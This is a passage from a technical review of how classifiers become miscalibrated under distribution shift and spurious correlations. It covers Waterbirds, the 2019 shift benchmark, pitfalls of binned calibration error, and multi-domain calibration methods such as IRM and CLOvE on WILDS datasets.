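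This fits Puli and colleagues' result better than it first appears to, because their model's 300 weights were too few to memorise 1,000 arbitrary examples but enough to fit the hundred or so exceptions. In both studies, the outcome depends on whether the model can fit the exceptions without the stable feature, which in turn depends on how many exceptions there are. This also explains why discarding data can help. Sagawa and colleagues found that, for large models, cutting down the majority groups worked much better than giving the rare groups more weight. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. In Waterbirds, cutting every group to 56 images would leave 224 in total.

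Once training error reaches zero, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so one would expect the large models to be more confident in their mistakes, as well as to make more of them in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues measured error rates but not confidence, so their results cannot confirm this.

### Learning the cue first

A cue can also crowd out a stable feature without memorisation. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a network that receives new examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorise. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs that are each 1 or −1, so it is 1 when they differ and −1 when they are the same. Neither input is useful without the other. A third input agrees with the label in most examples and is useful by itself, which makes it the simpler feature.

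The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training goes through distinct phases. After a very short initial phase, the weights on the spurious input grow exponentially and outgrow the other weights. Their growth then slows, while the weights that would capture the XOR rule stay small.

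The slowdown comes from the shape of the loss. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong class, which is 12% at a margin of 2 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. Once the spurious input has produced large margins for most examples, those examples contribute almost nothing further to training, so the model is slow to learn the stable feature, the XOR pattern, even though they contain it.

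As the number of inputs grows, accuracy at the end of the period covered by the proof approaches 100% on examples that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions. By then, the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the cue. But the theorem requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays fixed, as it would in a dataset like Waterbirds, the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the spurious feature in a separate group of neurons.

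### The network still encodes the bird

Trained networks also appear to contain both features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNets on their own versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
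|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, even the network trained without any mismatched birds recognised birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. The network had learned and retained the stable feature, but its last layer, which turns internal features into logits, gave the background too much weight.

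These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which has many photographs of birds, so they may have had good bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. A new linear classifier could usually recover the harder object from the network's features, even for some networks that got every mismatched image wrong. The classifier did worse when the cue was perfectly reliable in training and the object was much more complex than the digit, such as a car or truck. This setting is the closest to that of the XOR theorem, in which the cue has almost no exceptions.

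Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. A network can therefore recognise a bird and still be confidently wrong about it. Suppose a waterbird alone gives a margin of 3 in favour of the correct class, and a forest background contributes 8 in favour of "landbird". Against a grey background, the network predicts "waterbird" with 95% confidence. In the forest, the margin is −5 and the network predicts "landbird" with 99.3% confidence. If a water background contributed 8 in favour of "waterbird", the margin would be 11 and the confidence close to 100%.

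Temperature scaling would not correct the wrong prediction for the forest image, but retraining the last layer can change how much the background counts relative to the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on a small held-out set in which all four groups are equally common. Because the background no longer predicts the label in this set, the new layer relies mainly on the bird. The method greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but it requires knowing both the background and the label for each held-out image.

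Retraining the last layer might improve calibration too. The new layer learns from images that the network has not memorised, so confident mistakes raise its loss and limit how far the logits grow. If the background in the example contributed nothing after retraining, the waterbird would get the same 95% confidence in a forest as on a lake. But Kirichenko and colleagues base their argument for the method on accuracy, and a last layer that ranks the classes correctly can still give probabilities that are too high.

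## The 2019 shift benchmark: how calibration is measured on changed data

The Waterbirds experiments compare one training mix with one test set, so they cannot show how miscalibration grows with the size of a shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) changed their test data in steps and compared the usual remedies at each one. Until then, researchers had mostly tested calibration methods on data from the training distribution, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes. Later tests followed the benchmark's design, and its results also show how easily calibration scores can mislead.

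### The data and the methods

For images, Ovadia and colleagues used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They rotated or moved the MNIST digits. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, to the other two test sets at five levels of intensity, giving 80 altered copies of each set. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements from 37 million examples, and replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. For text, they trained a classifier on posts from ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten other topics. None of its possible answers could be right for those posts, so they could only check whether its confidence fell.

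The 2019 benchmark compared ordinary softmax confidence, temperature scaling fitted on unaltered held-out data, and several methods that average many predictions. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights (ten in most of these tests) and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times at test time, with random units switched off in each run, and averages the results. Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions made with weights sampled from those ranges.

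The table gives the ECE, in percent, across all altered versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
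| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling helped on images, mostly when the shift was small. On CIFAR-10, the lower quartile of its calibration error was 2.2%, better than the ensemble's 3.1%, but its upper quartile was 7 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did more harm than good.

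Ensembles did best on the heavily altered images. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. If one gives "cat" 95% and another gives "dog" 95%, the average is close to 50% for each. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. They also found that single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) did no better than smaller ones under medium or heavy corruption. But the ensembles were also the most accurate on corrupted images, so some of their advantage in ECE may come from making fewer mistakes.

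### What later work has kept

Later work supports the finding that shift makes models more confident relative to their accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite images. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under the middle level of simulated cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and almost every network became overconfident.

Later work also confirms that a temperature fitted on clean data becomes less useful under shift. Hekler and colleagues found that it can worsen calibration on images as well. For EVA, a recent image model, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at corruption level four and 3.4 points at level five. This is presumably because EVA starts out underconfident, so the fitted temperature raises its confidence, and the corruption then pushes confidence further above accuracy.

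The evidence is mixed on whether good calibration on clean data predicts good calibration after a shift. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods and found that it usually did not. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that the families that combined accuracy and calibration best on ImageNet generally did so on altered versions too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, however, the ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

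The case for ensembles has weakened most. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on unaltered data. On shifted data, the ensembles' calibration error was what one would expect from a single network with the same performance on unaltered data. This does not necessarily contradict the 2019 result for wider networks, because doubling a network's filters may not have made it as good as an ensemble on unaltered data. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble improves on its own members. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested ensembles on more realistic shifts and found them less confident but not reliably better calibrated. When the individual models were already well calibrated, averaging their predictions tended to make the ensemble underconfident.

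### What the Brier score and log loss add

A model that ignores its input can have an ECE of zero, as the constant "cat, 70%" answer showed. Ovadia and colleagues therefore reported two other scores. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\,(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0 (best) to 2, though some authors divide it by the number of classes. Log loss is another name for the negative log-likelihood from the earlier sections, and depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct class.

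Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. The next table compares four invented predictors on a task with two equally common classes.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% for each class | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 80% confident | 80% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 90% confident | 80% | 10 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
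| 99% confident | 80% | 19 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The ECE ranks the constant predictor equal to the best one, while both proper scores separate them. The proper scores differ on the last row. The model with 99% confidence is still better than guessing by Brier score but worse by log loss, because log loss rises without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Which score is preferable depends on how harmful a confident mistake is. Ovadia and colleagues warn that log loss can give too much weight to very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

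The Brier score also splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are and is 0.50 here. Resolution, which the first section called sharpness, is zero for the constant predictor and 0.18 for the others. Reliability is the squared calibration error. It is 0.02 for the model with 90% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.50 − 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.34. On the advertising data, most of the rise in Brier score came from reliability, so the models' probabilities had mainly become miscalibrated rather than uninformative.

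The same split shows how much recalibration would help. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that nobody can tell whether an ECE of 10 is a problem, and proposes reporting the share of the loss that recalibration would remove. In the table, recalibration would remove about 8% of the log loss at 90% confidence and 46% at 99%.

Reporting accuracy alongside ECE isn't enough to show whether a calibration improvement is meaningful. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibration can look state of the art unless researchers also report a score such as log loss. For example, a two-class model that is right on 95% of easy images at 97% confidence, and on 65% of equally many hard images at 70% confidence, has an ECE of 3.5 points. Giving every prediction 80% confidence reduces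 the ECE to zero and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it removes the distinction between easy and hard images and raises the log loss from 0.43 to 0.50. For similar reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

### How bins and small test sets change the ECE

Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 88% confidence, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 92%, of which 41 are right. With ten equal bins between 0 and 100%, a boundary at 90% separates the two groups. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each group, so the ECE is 10 points. With fifteen equal bins, both groups fall into the bin from 86.7% to 93.3%, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, and the ECE is zero.

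Wide bins hide errors in this way, and bins with too few images can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 images confidences close to 80%, and the tester sorts them into ten bins of 20. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy, and the gaps don't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute values. With 20,000 images in ten equal bins, the average gap would be about 0.7 points.

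*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) tested calibration estimates on simulated models whose true calibration error was known, using the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy rather than the average gap. Reliably detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 test examples, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10 points. Bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width, because many networks make most of their predictions with very high confidence, leaving the lower bins nearly empty. The choice of bins also affects which recalibration method looks best. When the usual ECE was used to choose among three methods for each of ten trained networks, the choice was the best method only three times. It was the best method seven times with the paper's own version of ECE,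 which uses equally filled bins and as many of them as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin.

Chance gaps are a particular problem in tests of distribution shift because their size depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues point out that they are largest when accuracy is near 50%. In a bin of 20 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, the average chance gap is about 4 points at 95% accuracy and 9 points at 50%. A corruption that lowers accuracy can therefore raise the measured ECE even if calibration stays perfect. In one set of networks, Minderer and colleagues found that whether more accurate models had lower or higher ECE depended on the number of bins.

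To avoid fixed bins, *V-ECE* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict the label from the first model's probabilities and measuring the difference between the two models' predictions. The result then depends on how well the second model learns, but the error this introduces may be smaller than the error from binning.

### Errors that cancel between domains

Pooling several domains can hide calibration errors, as a wide bin can. This happened with the two training domains of the coloured digits. Suppose that, at three hospitals, a model gives every prediction 80% confidence.

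| | Predictions | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 90% | −10 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 300 | 75% | +5 | 5 |
| Hospital C | 200 | 62.5% | +17.5 | 17.5 |
| All predictions pooled | 1,000 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, although the model is miscalibrated at every hospital. The average of the three hospitals' ECEs, weighted by size, is 10 points, which reveals the errors but not their direction. The signed gap for each hospital, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows that doctors in Hospital A should trust the model more and those in Hospital C should trust it less. The gap is positive when the model is overconfident.

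The sign also helps in judging a change over time. Hekler and colleagues found that ECE fell in recent image models under corruption, which looks like an improvement unless one knows that the models started out underconfident. But the signed gap can't replace the ECE, because errors in different bins can cancel, as they partly did in the first section's worked example.

Different kinds of shift also need separate results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the Swin-Tiny network had an ECE of 0.09 under the middle level of both cloud and motion blur. That was the lowest of all 16 networks for cloud, but only in the middle of the ranking for motion blur. A user could not tell from an average over both which network to choose for cloudy images.

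### Separating calibration from accuracy

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is exactly mean confidence minus accuracy, so higher accuracy lowers it even if confidence stays the same, as the first section noted. In this invented comparison, two methods reach the same ECE on a target domain by different routes:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 85% | 25 |
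| Method A | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| Method B | 60% | 75% | 15 |

Method A makes fewer mistakes but is no less confident on data where it often fails. Method B makes as many mistakes as before but is less confident. Reporting accuracy, mean confidence and ECE together is enough to tell them apart.

Method B may be less confident on all data, not just where it is more likely to be wrong. In one case described in *Beyond Accuracy*, replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model that represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Testers therefore need the same figures for the source domain. The Brier score and log loss help to show whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but both also improve with accuracy, so they aren't enough on their own.

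The alternative is to compare models of equal accuracy, as Abe and colleagues did by matching each ensemble with a larger single network. Minderer and colleagues had too many models to match in pairs, so they fitted a straight line that predicts the Brier score or log loss from the error rate and checked which models did better or worse than the line predicted. They also compared models after temperature scaling on clean data, which removes differences caused only by general overconfidence or underconfidence.

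Accuracy gains are still just as valuable. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that passes its least confident cases to a person, and compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network was the better choice at every practical rate of referral. But to learn whether a training method makes confidence more trustworthy, a researcher has to subtract the part of the improvement that comes from accuracy.

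### Estimating calibration without target labels

Mean confidence on a target domain needs no labels, but accuracy does. Under covariate shift, labelled source examples can stand in for the missing labels if each one counts in proportion to how much more common its kind of input is in the target domain:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the calibration loss on the source data, weighted in this way, equals the loss on the target data. In the first section's X-ray example, half of the source images at 80% confidence were sharp (95% right) and half were blurred (65% right), but only one in ten was sharp in the new hospital. Each sharp image therefore gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each blurred one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 × 95% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 65% = 68%, so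 the model is overconfident by 12 points in the new hospital. The calculation uses no labels from there.

The source and target distributions of real images are unknown, so *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and computes the weights from its probabilities. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image a 90% chance of coming from the target domain, the image's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

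This fails if the target domain has inputs that the source lacks, because no labelled example can represent them. Chest X-rays may be such a case. A network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, which suggests that a classifier of this kind would find almost no overlap. Even where the domains overlap, a few examples may carry most of the weight. In the Waterbirds experiment by Choi and colleagues, mismatched images make up about 5% of the validation set but would have to supply half of the estimate.

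Reweighting also fails when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, and in this case there is no sign of the failure. Reweighting the coloured training digits to match the reversed domain reproduces the earlier covariate-shift case, in which accuracy and confidence fall by the same amount. The estimated ECE is therefore zero, while the true ECE is 64 points.

Other methods also depend on assumptions, though different ones. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) weights source examples by how much more common their class is in the target domain, which is correct if the inputs within each class look the same in both domains. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) estimates an upper limit on the target error by training a second classifier that agrees with the first on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data, excluding regions where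 the domains overlap. Together with mean confidence, such a limit would also bound the overconfidence. But the general formula includes a term for how much the correct labelling differs between domains, which can't be calculated without target labels. Mishra and Liu set this term to zero by assuming that the labelling is the same, which is untrue of the coloured digits.

A few target labels can therefore be more useful than a sophisticated estimate. Fifty labelled images from the reversed domain would put the accuracy at around 10%, give or take about 4 points, which is enough to show that 74% confidence is far too high. Detecting smaller errors requires the much larger samples that Roelofs and colleagues calculated.

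### What corruption tests miss

Blurring a photograph makes it harder to recognise but doesn't change which backgrounds appear with which birds. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, which change only the images and keep the classes and task fixed. It presents its results as findings about corruption, not about distribution shift in general.

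A corruption test can favour a model that relies on a spurious cue. Suppose a model classifies the coloured digits by colour alone, with 85% confidence, and a tester increasingly blurs pictures from the training pool. As long as the colour remains visible, the model stays 85% accurate and its ECE stays at zero. A model that uses shape loses accuracy as the digits become unreadable, and may become overconfident. The test would therefore favour the colour model, even though it would be only 10% accurate at 85% confidence once the colours reversed.

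The 2019 advertising test comes closer to a change in the cues, because replacing categories with random values weakens their relation to clicks. It was also the test in which temperature scaling had a higher median ECE than ordinary confidence, and ensembles no longer had an advantage in ECE. But random replacement can only make a cue uninformative. Testing what happens when a cue points to the wrong answer requires domains in which the cue's relation to the label differs.

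## Hospitals and satellite images: calibrating in every training domain

Training data from several hospitals can reveal a spurious cue that a corruption test would miss. Wald and colleagues, whose Colored MNIST networks appeared in the second section, built a set of methods on this idea. Their example is a model that estimates a patient's chance of being ill. Suppose that, among patients with a score of 0.9, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind the score are then related to illness differently in the two hospitals, and the model may well be using a spurious cue. If 90% are ill in both, that may be a sign of robustness.

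### One score, one meaning

Multi-domain calibration requires every score to be correct in every training domain:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha,\, E = e) = \alpha \quad \text{for every score } \alpha \text{ and training domain } e$$

Here $f(X)$ is the probability the model gives to one fixed class, such as "ill", and $E$ is the domain. Calibration on pooled data requires these probabilities to match the observed frequencies only on average over the domains. A score of 90% would therefore pass if 85% of the patients who received it were ill in one hospital and 95% in another of the same size.

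A weaker property is invariance, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every domain. If 85% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill in both hospitals, the model is invariant but miscalibrated, and replacing 0.9 with 0.85 everywhere corrects it. Wald and colleagues prove that for any invariant classifier, a single function of the score makes it calibrated in all the training domains without raising its squared error in any of them. Conversely, a classifier that is calibrated in all of them is invariant. If 85% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, no function of the score can calibrate the model in both, because it would have to turn 0.9 into two different numbers.

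Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built the coloured digits, has the same aim. It splits a network into a part that computes features and a final classifier, and looks for features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Colour fails this test because the best prediction from it differs between a domain where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and one where it does so 80% of the time. Kamath and colleagues show that, for squared error and log loss, features pass this test exactly when the average label for any given feature values is the same in every domain. If the only feature is the model's own score, this is the invariance just described.

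The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracies for reasons other than a spurious cue. In the first section's example, a model gave 80% confidence to both sharp and blurred X-rays, although it was right more often on the sharp ones. Its accuracy at 80% confidence would differ between two hospitals with different shares of blurred images, even if it used only the lungs to make its predictions.

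Differences in disease rates between hospitals cause a similar problem. Wald and colleagues assume that the hospital affects the label only through inputs that the model can observe, such as smoking habits. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another for reasons that the X-ray doesn't show, a detector that uses only the lungs can't be calibrated at both. The hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied probably violate this assumption, because their pneumonia rates were very different.

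### How many hospitals are enough

Wald and colleagues prove a result for linear classifiers with unlimited data, assuming that features are normally distributed within each class. The stable features have the same distribution in every domain, while the means and spreads of the spurious ones vary. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, it must give those features zero weight, so it will also be calibrated in unseen domains. The only exceptions are sets of domains whose means and spreads line up exactly, which have probability zero.

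To see why the number of domains matters, take one stable feature, such as the state of the lungs, and one spurious feature, such as a mark on the X-ray. Label the classes 1 and −1 and make them equally common. The stable feature has mean 1 or −1, depending on the class, and variance 1. In domain $e$, the spurious feature has mean $\mu_e$ or $-\mu_e$ and variance $v_e$. A classifier that gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of $s$ can be calibrated in every domain, after rescaling, only if this ratio is the same in all of them:

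$$\frac{1 + s\mu_e}{1 + s^2 v_e}$$

The numerator is the mean score in the positive class, and the denominator is the variance of the score within a class. Their ratio determines how quickly the odds of the label rise with the score.

Ignoring the mark ($s = 0$) always satisfies the condition, but with two hospitals it isn't the only solution. Suppose the mark has $\mu = 1$ and $v = 2$ at Hospital A, and $\mu = 1/3$ and $v = 1$ at Hospital B. With $s = 1$, the ratio is 2/3 at both, so a model that relies on the mark as much as on the lungs can be perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. At a third hospital, where the mark points the other way ($\mu = -1$, $v = 1$), the two features cancel out, and the model is right half the time at a mean confidence of about 77%. Including that hospital in training would have exposed the problem, because the ratio there is zero rather than 2/3.

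With one spurious feature, two domains are too few and three are enough, as the theorem states. Real data rarely come from many domains. Wald and colleagues' experiment on tissue images has four training hospitals, which would rule out only one spurious feature under the general theorem. Neural networks also aren't linear in their inputs, and they may pick up many spurious features. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the approach on networks but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

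### Choosing, adjusting and training a model

The simplest way to use multi-domain calibration is to choose between trained models. Wald and colleagues first recalibrate each candidate, because a badly miscalibrated model may need only a simple correction. They then compute its ECE on held-out examples from each training domain and choose the model with the lowest average. Candidates must also reach a minimum accuracy, which rules out constant predictors.

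Another option is to adjust a trained model's scores with isotonic regression, which minimises squared error on held-out examples without reversing the order of any two scores. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class, for instance by raising a score from 0.4 to 0.6. Wald and colleagues' robust version minimises the squared error in the domain where it is largest, instead of the error on pooled data.

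That target differs slightly from calibration in every domain. If we use only the patients with a score of 0.9 in the opening example, with equal numbers from each hospital, ordinary isotonic regression leaves the score at 0.90, which is off by 5 points in both hospitals. The robust version lowers it to 0.85, which is correct in the first hospital and off by 10 points in the second. The first hospital has the larger squared error because its outcomes are less predictable, so the method fits that hospital alone.

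CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) instead adds a calibration penalty to the training loss in each domain:

$$\sum_{e} \bigl[\ell^e(f) + \lambda\, r^e(f)\bigr], \qquad r^e(f) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - \hat p_i)(c_j - \hat p_j)\,k(\hat p_i, \hat p_j)$$

Here $\ell^e$ is the ordinary loss in domain $e$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second sum runs over all pairs of the domain's $m$ examples. The model's confidence on example $i$ is $\hat p_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel $k(\hat p_i, \hat p_j) = e^{-2.5(\hat p_i - \hat p_j)^2}$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. It replaces the ECE's bins with a smooth weighting, so gradient descent can minimise the penalty.

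If a model makes every prediction with 90% confidence, the kernel is always 1 and the penalty is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If its accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 in each. The penalty would be zero if it were computed on the pooled data. But small batches make the penalty noisy. For 64 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model with 90% confidence, chance alone produces an average penalty of 0.0014.

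With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the model is calibrated in every training domain. A constant prediction can also meet this condition, so training still needs the ordinary loss to push the model towards more useful predictions.

### Why IRMv1 can miss the cue

IRM in its full form is hard to optimise, because checking a set of features means finding the best classifier for them in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, IRMv1, which multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ and asks whether changing $w$ from 1 would lower the loss in any domain. Its penalty is the squared slope of the loss at that point:

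$$\lambda\,\bigl|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, \mathcal{L}_e(w \cdot f)\bigr|^2$$

With log loss, multiplying the logits by $w$ is temperature scaling with $T = 1/w$. The penalty is therefore zero whenever the best temperature in every training domain is 1. A model can meet that condition and still be miscalibrated, because overconfidence at some scores can balance underconfidence at others.

This happens in the version of the two-bit problem where shape is the stronger cue. Kamath and colleagues calculated the predictor with the lowest training loss among those with no IRMv1 penalty in either domain. They used squared error and predictions between −1 and 1. The table converts these predictions to probabilities and adds the resulting calibration errors.

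| Predictor | Confidence, cues agree | Confidence, cues disagree | ECE in the two training domains (points) | ECE, colour reversed (points) | Squared-error loss, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.9% | 72.3% | 1.1 and 1.1 | 30.1 | 0.28 |
| No IRMv1 penalty | 97.8% | 64.7% | 1.5 and 4.0 | 36.5 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

In both training domains, the IRMv1 predictor is slightly overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. It depends on colour more than the ERM predictor does and is worse calibrated in all three domains. The shape-only predictor also has zero IRMv1 penalty, but IRMv1 doesn't select it because its training loss is higher. CLOvE's penalty is zero for the shape-only predictor and positive for the IRMv1 and ERM predictors.

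More domains would not necessarily help. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that under squared error this failure can occur whenever shape is wrong in less than 14.6% of cases, even with infinitely many additional training domains. In the original coloured digits, where shape is wrong 25% of the time, IRMv1 does find the shape-only predictor. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that IRM can often be expected to do no better than ERM. In its non-linear example, a classifier comes extremely close to satisfying the IRM objective but relies on spurious features for most test inputs.

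Wald and colleagues tested the difference on networks, with the roles of the cues swapped. Colour predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in every domain, while shape did so 90% and 80% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. They trained 100 networks with each method. Most of the CLOvE networks had a test loss close to that of the best predictor using colour alone. The IRMv1 networks varied more, and the one that best met its training objective had about the loss expected from the theoretical failure. On the original coloured digits, both methods produced networks close to the shape-only predictor, and IRMv1 did so more often.

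Among networks trained on Colored MNIST, those with lower average ECE in the training domains tended to be more accurate after the shift (correlation −0.92). The network that Wald and colleagues chose by ECE classified about 65% of the reversed images correctly, compared with 11% for the one chosen by validation accuracy. However, they had to set the minimum accuracy below 75%, the most a network can achieve from shape alone. With a higher minimum, accuracy on the reversed images dropped sharply, and nobody knows what the limit is for real data.

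### New hospitals, later years and rare groups

For more realistic tests, Wald and colleagues used WILDS, a collection of datasets whose domains differ in ways that occur in practice:

- Camelyon17 asks whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The training images come from four hospitals in the Netherlands and the test images from a fifth, whose images looked the most different.
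- FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. Its domains are eight groups that comments may mention, such as women or Muslims, and the score is the accuracy for the worst group.

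The table gives test accuracies, in percent, for models first trained with ERM. The isotonic figures come from an earlier version of the paper, in which the FMoW and Camelyon17 models had the same starting accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | Isotonic, pooled | Isotonic, robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
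| CivilComments, worst group | 63.7 | – | – | 80.4 |

Only part of these large gains can be credited to calibrating each domain separately. On Camelyon17, pooled isotonic regression, which ignores the hospitals, did as well as the robust version. It also produced much of the gain on CivilComments. In the earlier version of the paper, pooled regression raised the ERM model's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 76.4%, compared with 79.9% for the robust version. The clearest evidence that the domains matter comes from FMoW, where pooled regression barely helped.

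The Camelyon17 result is also uncertain. The ERM models' accuracy in the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 14 points over four training runs, larger than the 9-point gain from CLOvE. Camelyon17 tests models on a hospital absent from training, and FMoW tests them on later years than those in training. However, the FMoW regions and the CivilComments groups all appear in the training data.

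CLOvE also used labelled data that the ERM models did not train on. Wald and colleagues trained a small network on the original network's internal features, using validation examples that included 15,000 images from each of the four Camelyon17 hospitals. The Waterbirds experiments showed that retraining the last layer on held-out data can raise accuracy considerably even without a calibration penalty. Those experiments used balanced groups, so the effect might be smaller here. Wald and colleagues did not compare CLOvE with the same small network trained without the penalty, which would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of retraining on additional data.

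These results all measure accuracy. CLOvE works by reducing calibration error, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports ECE in the new hospital or the later years. Calibration probably improved somewhat. If mean confidence in the fifth hospital stayed the same, the gain in accuracy alone would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by 9 points. It is unknown whether CLOvE also made the model less confident on images it was likely to get wrong.

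### When the network has memorised the training data

Fitting CLOvE to held-out examples makes sense because the calibration penalty on training examples can be close to zero whether or not the network uses a spurious cue. This happens when the network has memorised its training data, so that it gets every example right in every domain, and its confidence is also close to 100%.

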